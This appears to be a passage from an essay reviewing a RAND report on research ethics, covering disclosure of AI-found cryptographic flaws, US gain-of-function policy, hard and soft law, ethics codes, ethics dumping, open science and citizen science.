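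Work like this needs no human participants, so only six of the ten principles apply, and none of the six raises an obvious objection to how the researchers did it. But the principles conflict on what they should do with the results. Under the principle of integrity, they should report their findings fully. Duty to society gives them a reason to wait, because an attacker could use the same report to harm people who rely on the affected systems but had no part in the study.

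Anthropic seems to decide whether to publish a finding by considering how it could be used, publishing when nobody can exploit it and holding back when somebody might. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, described AI-found attacks that did not affect any system in use. In November the company published further results, on a family of methods meant to resist quantum computers, after sharing them privately with several cryptographers. An independent review group found that these results did not break any deployed standard in practice.

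Secrecy probably harms defenders less here than it usually would. According to the two companies, the newer "post-quantum" standards rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses, so organizations can protect themselves by switching without knowing exactly what is wrong with the old standards. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching in the first half of 2027.

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that researchers should disclose discoveries that threaten systems in use carefully, in coordination with governments and other cryptographers. Experts need time to assess the discovery and prepare a fix. But she opposes slowing the research itself, because cryptography became trustworthy through decades of open research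 in which people tried to break it, and because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If friendly researchers slow down, adversaries may find the same flaws first.

Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as the article discloses, but her argument is sound for most cryptographers. It is less complete for AI companies, which also build the models that could let others repeat the discovery. An AI company that finds flaws early helps defenders only if they finish switching before comparable models become widely available. Her point that discoveries spread also implies that secrecy can only delay that spread.

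Outsiders also cannot check what the companies say. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that on December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA) described the discoveries as a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information. The same day, three federal bodies, including the NSA, issued a statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. The outlet also worries that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult.

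Independent review under confidentiality would address much of this concern. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, praises the group that reviewed Anthropic's November results and calls for more institutions like it. She argues that researchers, journalists and commentators should sometimes wait before speaking, because rumors about broken encryption can damage trust more than the flaws themselves. In their December statement, Anthropic and OpenAI mention close work with the government but no independent reviewers.

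### US policy on dangerous biological research

In biology, the US government now judges some research by its possible consequences before the work begins. Its 2024 policy relied on closer review of risky experiments. In May 2025, President Trump ordered funding agencies to pause or review projects that might involve "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which gives a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily. He also called for stricter rules. A new policy followed in July 2026 and was due to take effect in mid-November. It ends federal support for such research and creates a government board to review proposals that might fall under the ban, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

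The Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网) reports in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) that the policy covers seven banned categories and appears to apply to all pathogens. Researchers who break the rules can lose their federal funding and be barred from new federal life-science grants for up to five years. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter control, told Huxiu's source that the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice. Others complained that its wording is too broad for researchers to tell in advance whether an experiment is allowed. About half of the 40 projects paused in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

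The American Society for Microbiology, whose code condemns biological weapons, also objects to the new policy. It says the policy bans such broad categories of research that it would weaken the country's ability to respond to outbreaks. These complaints support Weinbaum and colleagues' warning that uses are hard to foresee, though they are a better argument for narrowing the categories than for ignoring consequences. For now the policy applies only to federally supported research, and a working group will consider what to do about privately funded work.

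## How research ethics is enforced, and how the report has been used

The US policy on dangerous biological research relies mainly on the threat of losing federal funding. In a short chapter on monitoring and enforcement, Weinbaum and colleagues compare the penalties a researcher can face, from prison to expulsion from a professional society.

### Hard law, soft law and the scale of sanctions

Weinbaum and colleagues call national, state and local laws "hard law" and every other means of enforcing ethics "soft law". The two can conflict. Under the American Medical Association's code, which they quote, doctors' ethical responsibilities usually go beyond their legal duties. Under the same code, an acquittal does not prove that a doctor acted ethically, and in exceptional cases doctors should put ethics above an unjust law.

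The table below gives the authors' ranking of these mechanisms, starting with the harshest for the researcher.

| Mechanism | Example | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| National, state and local laws (hard law) | Criminal statutes | Prison, probation or fines |
| Treaties | Biological Weapons Convention | New national laws; in severe cases, an international prosecution or UN sanctions |
| Rules of certifying associations | American Medical Association's code | Temporary or permanent loss of the ability to do research |
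| International declarations | Declaration of Helsinki | New national laws |
| Employers' codes of conduct | RAND's own code | Loss of a job |
| Rules of membership societies | Code of the IEEE, an engineers' society | Expulsion |

The order is only approximate. For example, declarations rank above employers, even though an employer can fire people and a declaration carries no direct penalty. Weinbaum and colleagues know of no research ethics case that the International Criminal Court has taken up. In the United States, the worst penalty a doctor faces under "soft law", losing their license, depends on hard law because state medical boards revoke licenses under state law.

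More seriously, the scale has no row for journals or funders, which seem to impose the most common penalties. Armond, Gordijn and colleagues (2021), in *A scoping review of the literature featuring research ethics and research integrity*, collected 238 cases from academic publications and could identify the consequences in 141. Journals retracted papers in 45.4 percent of those, and researchers lost the right to apply for funding in 35.5 percent. Employers fired or suspended someone in 12.8 percent, and someone went to prison in three cases (2.1 percent). Expulsion from a professional society is not among the consequences listed.

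Published cases are not typical, because institutions keep most investigations confidential and journals write about scandals. About 81 percent of the cases came from medicine and health. More than half involved invented or falsified data, which a journal can at least correct by retracting the paper. About a fifth involved breaches of rules such as those on consent and ethics approval, where a retraction does little for any participant already harmed.

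### Why codes are not enough

Weinbaum and colleagues call ethics codes necessary but insufficient, first because the bodies that write and promote them have little power. Membership of a professional society is voluntary, and losing it may not affect a scientist's career. Journals see a study only after it has ended and rely on the researcher's institution to have supervised it. An author rejected by one journal can usually publish elsewhere. Even a retraction may come too late. The paper that suggested a link between vaccines and autism had already helped create a lasting movement against vaccination by the time it was retracted.

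Universities and other employers have more power, but the authors describe their oversight as "intrinsically reactive". Someone has to notice a problem, investigate it and act on the findings, and each step can fail. Institutional review boards (IRBs) are less reactive because they examine a plan before work begins. But a board depends on what researchers tell it, and in the Zurich case the committee's decisions were not binding.

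The other reason the report gives is that careers reward publication. Competition for grants, jobs and promotions puts pressure on researchers "to rush into print, cut corners", according to four prominent American biologists it quotes. Universities benefit from having eminent scientists on their staff, which gives them a reason not to look too closely at those scientists' conduct. More paperwork may not help. The same biologists complained that regulatory reporting was taking up a growing share of the day, and the RAND team worried that a "compliance mentality" could be counterproductive.

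The Global Research Council's *Research Ethics, Integrity and Culture in the Context of Rapid-results Research*, a 2021 discussion paper for public research funders, also treats the pressure to publish as a persistent threat. It recommends that funders make integrity a condition for getting and keeping money and adopt sanctions for organizations as well as individuals. This seems a sensible response to universities protecting their star researchers, since a university that could lose its own funding would have more reason to investigate.

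### Do codes change what people do?

One view is that codes and training shape conduct, because nobody observes most of the decisions a researcher makes. Weinbaum and colleagues quote the philosopher Michael Davis, who argues that a code solves a coordination problem. An engineer who refuses to cut corners may lose out to a colleague who will, but if most engineers follow the same code, she loses less by refusing. Weinbaum and colleagues also stress the influence of the laboratory, where young researchers copy the good and bad habits of whoever runs it. Their most encouraging example is biotechnology, including amateur biology, where US officials have had some success in promoting training and self-monitoring, although the report cites only one interview for this.

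The opposing view is that only credible sanctions work. Davis's argument partly supports this view, since the engineer has to believe that her competitors will follow the code too, and those who would profit from breaking it need a reason not to. The experts RAND interviewed thought both were important.

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested how the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) affects decisions. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that the company had strong ethical standards. The others read that its culture was based on the ACM code, saw a short version of the code and could open the full text. All participants then considered 11 dilemmas, such as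 whether to copy work onto a personal drive to finish it at home, and chose one of two actions or "unsure".

The researchers found no statistically significant difference on any of the dilemmas, among either students or professionals, though they acknowledge that a larger sample might have produced one. The widest gap was among professionals on a dilemma about intellectual property, where 35 of the 49 who saw the code (71 percent) chose one of the actions, compared with 28 of the 56 who did not see it (50 percent). An effect that large would matter if it were real, but with so many comparisons, the study was too small to distinguish it from chance.

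Other features of the design made an effect hard to find. The control group had just read about strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared a specific code with a general reminder to be ethical. On the question about the personal drive, almost everyone chose to stay at work, which left little room for the code to improve their answers. The experiment also measured only what participants said they would do.

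The study did find one difference, unrelated to the code. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers programmed diesel cars to reduce their emissions during tests. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal said they would write such software, and the other students were significantly more willing to. McNamara and colleagues suggest that well-known cases may influence developers more than codes do. That is plausible, but students who follow the news may differ in other ways. The scandal had also cost Volkswagen about $30 billion by then, so the students may have been responding to the punishment as much as to the ethics.

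Earlier research was mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when there was a code, and two that found no significant effect, including the 1998 study of business students whose method they adapted. Their own result is good evidence that handing people a code once does little. It does not show whether years of training work, and it cannot show that sanctions work better, since none of the participants faced a penalty. Codes would be useful even if they changed nobody's mind, because it is hard to discipline someone fairly for breaking an unwritten rule.

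### Soft law and hard law for AI

Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, who co-wrote the RAND report, later catalogued soft law for AI with Gary Marchant, an Arizona State University law professor whom the RAND team had interviewed. Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* reports that they found 634 programs published between 2001 and 2019, about 90 percent of them from 2017 to 2019. Only about 30 percent of the programs publicly mention any mechanism for enforcement or implementation.

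Even this figure probably overstates how many programs could punish anyone, because the mechanisms include training staff, setting aside a budget and appointing a committee, according to *Soft law 2.0*, which describes the same catalogue. Some organizations may have unpublished procedures, though. Nearly four-fifths of the programs are principles, recommendations or strategies. Only 23 are professional guidelines or codes of conduct, the kind of document Weinbaum and colleagues collected, so the catalogue is better evidence about AI policy in general than about research ethics.

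Gutierrez (2021), in *Transitioning From Ideas to Action*, writes that soft law's most cited weakness is its reliance on aligned incentives, because organizations comply only if they think it is in their interest. *Soft law 2.0* suggests making compliance a condition for something they want, such as insurance, a grant or publication in a leading journal. The threat of regulation can also help. Video game publishers, for example, created their own rating system to avoid it. These proposals narrow the gap between the two views of enforcement, since a funder can impose a serious penalty without a new law.

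In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, Marchant accepts that soft law is far from perfect but thinks the alternatives may be worse. His argument is strongest when a technology changes faster than legislators can act, and weaker when the risks are already familiar, as when researchers experiment on people without their consent.

Some rules for AI have become legally binding since the RAND team did its work in 2018, but they only partly cover research. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts AI systems developed solely for scientific research. It does cover testing in real-world conditions, and generally requires informed consent when developers test high-risk systems this way. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to report serious incidents and to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. It can apply to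 models that a company uses only internally, but it does not cover how research participants are treated.

The US federal government still relies heavily on soft law. The Federation of American Scientists points out that companies face no legal penalty for departing from the voluntary risk assessment framework in a 2026 executive order. Marchant writes in a recent abstract that the federal government is not regulating AI and is threatening to override the laws of states that do.

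### Research that moves abroad

National laws apply only within a country's borders, so researchers can avoid strict rules by working elsewhere. Weinbaum and colleagues distinguish this practice, called ethics dumping, from research that has to take place abroad, such as an anthropologist's study of a particular people.

Defenders of moving drug trials to industrializing countries say companies are responding to the US regulator, the FDA, which they consider too conservative and too demanding about data. A drug that is only slightly better than existing ones needs a large trial to prove it. Defenders add that patients in these countries tend to have fewer potential drug interactions, which makes the results easier to interpret. Participants may also get medical care they could not otherwise afford, and their communities may gain clinics and jobs.

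These benefits can be real, but they do not justify giving participants less protection. A company could recruit patients in another country for good scientific reasons and still follow the rules it would follow at home. The benefits also create a problem, because people who can see a doctor only by joining a trial are not entirely free to refuse.

Placebos are a hard case because the care patients normally receive differs between countries. Researchers cannot easily justify giving half their patients a placebo where those patients would normally receive an effective drug, but where patients would normally receive nothing, researchers can argue that a placebo leaves nobody worse off. The Declaration of Helsinki limits placebo use, but the FDA moved to guidelines that European, Japanese and American regulators had written with the drug industry. These base the standard of care on what people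 would receive locally, so researchers can use more placebos in places with poor care.

One remedy is for researchers to follow their home country's rules wherever they work. The European Commission requires projects it funds abroad to comply with European law, local law and international standards. Researchers must also obtain local ethics approval and genuine consent, allowing for differences in language, education and literacy. The projects should benefit participants and their communities.

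This remedy depends on the quality of the home rules. It would not settle the dispute over placebos, because the American rule itself refers to local care. A funder's conditions also do not bind a company that pays for its own trial. Funders' strict rules may unintentionally encourage researchers to move to other jurisdictions, which was one of the concerns behind the RAND study.

The other remedy is to involve the community in planning the research. In 2017 the San, an indigenous people of southern Africa, published their own code of research ethics with support from TRUST, a three-year project funded by the European Union. The San require researchers to agree to the code before starting work. TRUST also produced a general code for research in resource-poor settings.

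The San code does not fit on the report's scale of sanctions, but the San can enforce it by refusing to take part in research. Refusal is a strong sanction against a geneticist or anthropologist who wants to study the San, but a much weaker one against a drug company that can recruit patients in another country. It also does not let the San take back samples or data that researchers already have. The two remedies therefore work best together, with funders setting minimum protections and communities deciding whether to join a study.

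### Open publication and citizen science

Open science, the practice of making data, code and results freely available, makes it easier for outsiders to check research. But Weinbaum and colleagues warn that open publication can weaken the review of papers before they appear. Traditional journals charge readers, but many open journals charge authors for each paper they accept, which gives the journals a reason to accept bad ones. Researchers also post papers online before any formal review, a practice that began in physics. Readers can criticize these papers afterwards, but there is no guarantee that anyone qualified will do so.

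Open publication could also leave professional societies with less money for ethics codes and for accrediting university courses, because many of them depend on income from their journals. But traditional review sometimes fails too, as when a prestigious journal published the paper linking vaccines to autism. Readers with the full data may also find errors that a reviewer would miss.

Both kinds of review come after the study, too late to protect participants. In *Why Institutional Review Boards Should Have a Role in the Open Science Movement*, Grant and Bouskill (2019) argue for involving these boards, which see a study's plan in advance. A board could, for example, ask researchers to register their methods before collecting data and to tell participants who will be able to see the data.

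Citizen science, which is research by people without formal credentials, often involves no institutional review board (IRB). IRBs usually belong to universities, hospitals and companies, although independent ones exist. Weinbaum and colleagues note that community laboratories, where amateurs share equipment, may offer training and have some rules about what members can do. Someone who edits bacteria at home has no such supervision and could accidentally release a harmful organism.

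Most of the penalties in the report's table also have little force against amateurs, who may have no research job, license or society membership to lose. Funders and editors have little influence over amateurs who don't seek grants or journal publication. That leaves persuasion and the law, which is usually enforced after something has gone wrong. The report suggests that professional societies discuss ethics with citizen scientists, and that the websites organizing their projects at least inform them about ethics.

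This proposal is modest, but requiring full ethics review would discourage the many citizen scientists who only count birds or measure pollution in their neighborhoods, with little benefit. It would make more sense to focus review on the few projects that experiment on people, collect sensitive data or modify organisms.

### How the report has been used

Weinbaum and colleagues hoped that researchers, professional societies, funders and regulators would use their report when writing codes for new fields. There appears to be no public evidence that any government, funder or professional society has based a policy or code on it.

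The clearest academic use of the report is in a Cambridge University Press textbook on clinical research, where the chapter *Clinical Research Ethics* (Schmaling and Kaplan, 2025) includes it among about sixty references, along with the Belmont Report and the Declaration of Helsinki. The chapter covers the history of research ethics, conflicts of interest, the weaknesses of IRBs and the use of placebos, all of which the RAND report also discusses. The University of Azuay in Ecuador hosts a copy of the report on its ethics site, and a university library in Malaysia lists it in its catalogue, but this doesn't show that anyone has applied it.

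Public funders were among the RAND report's intended readers, but the Global Research Council paper, which covers much of the same ground, does not include the report among its about two dozen listed sources. It does list a 2017 National Academies report on research integrity that Weinbaum and colleagues also used. Funders and review boards may still have consulted the RAND report without citing it, as people often do with reference works.
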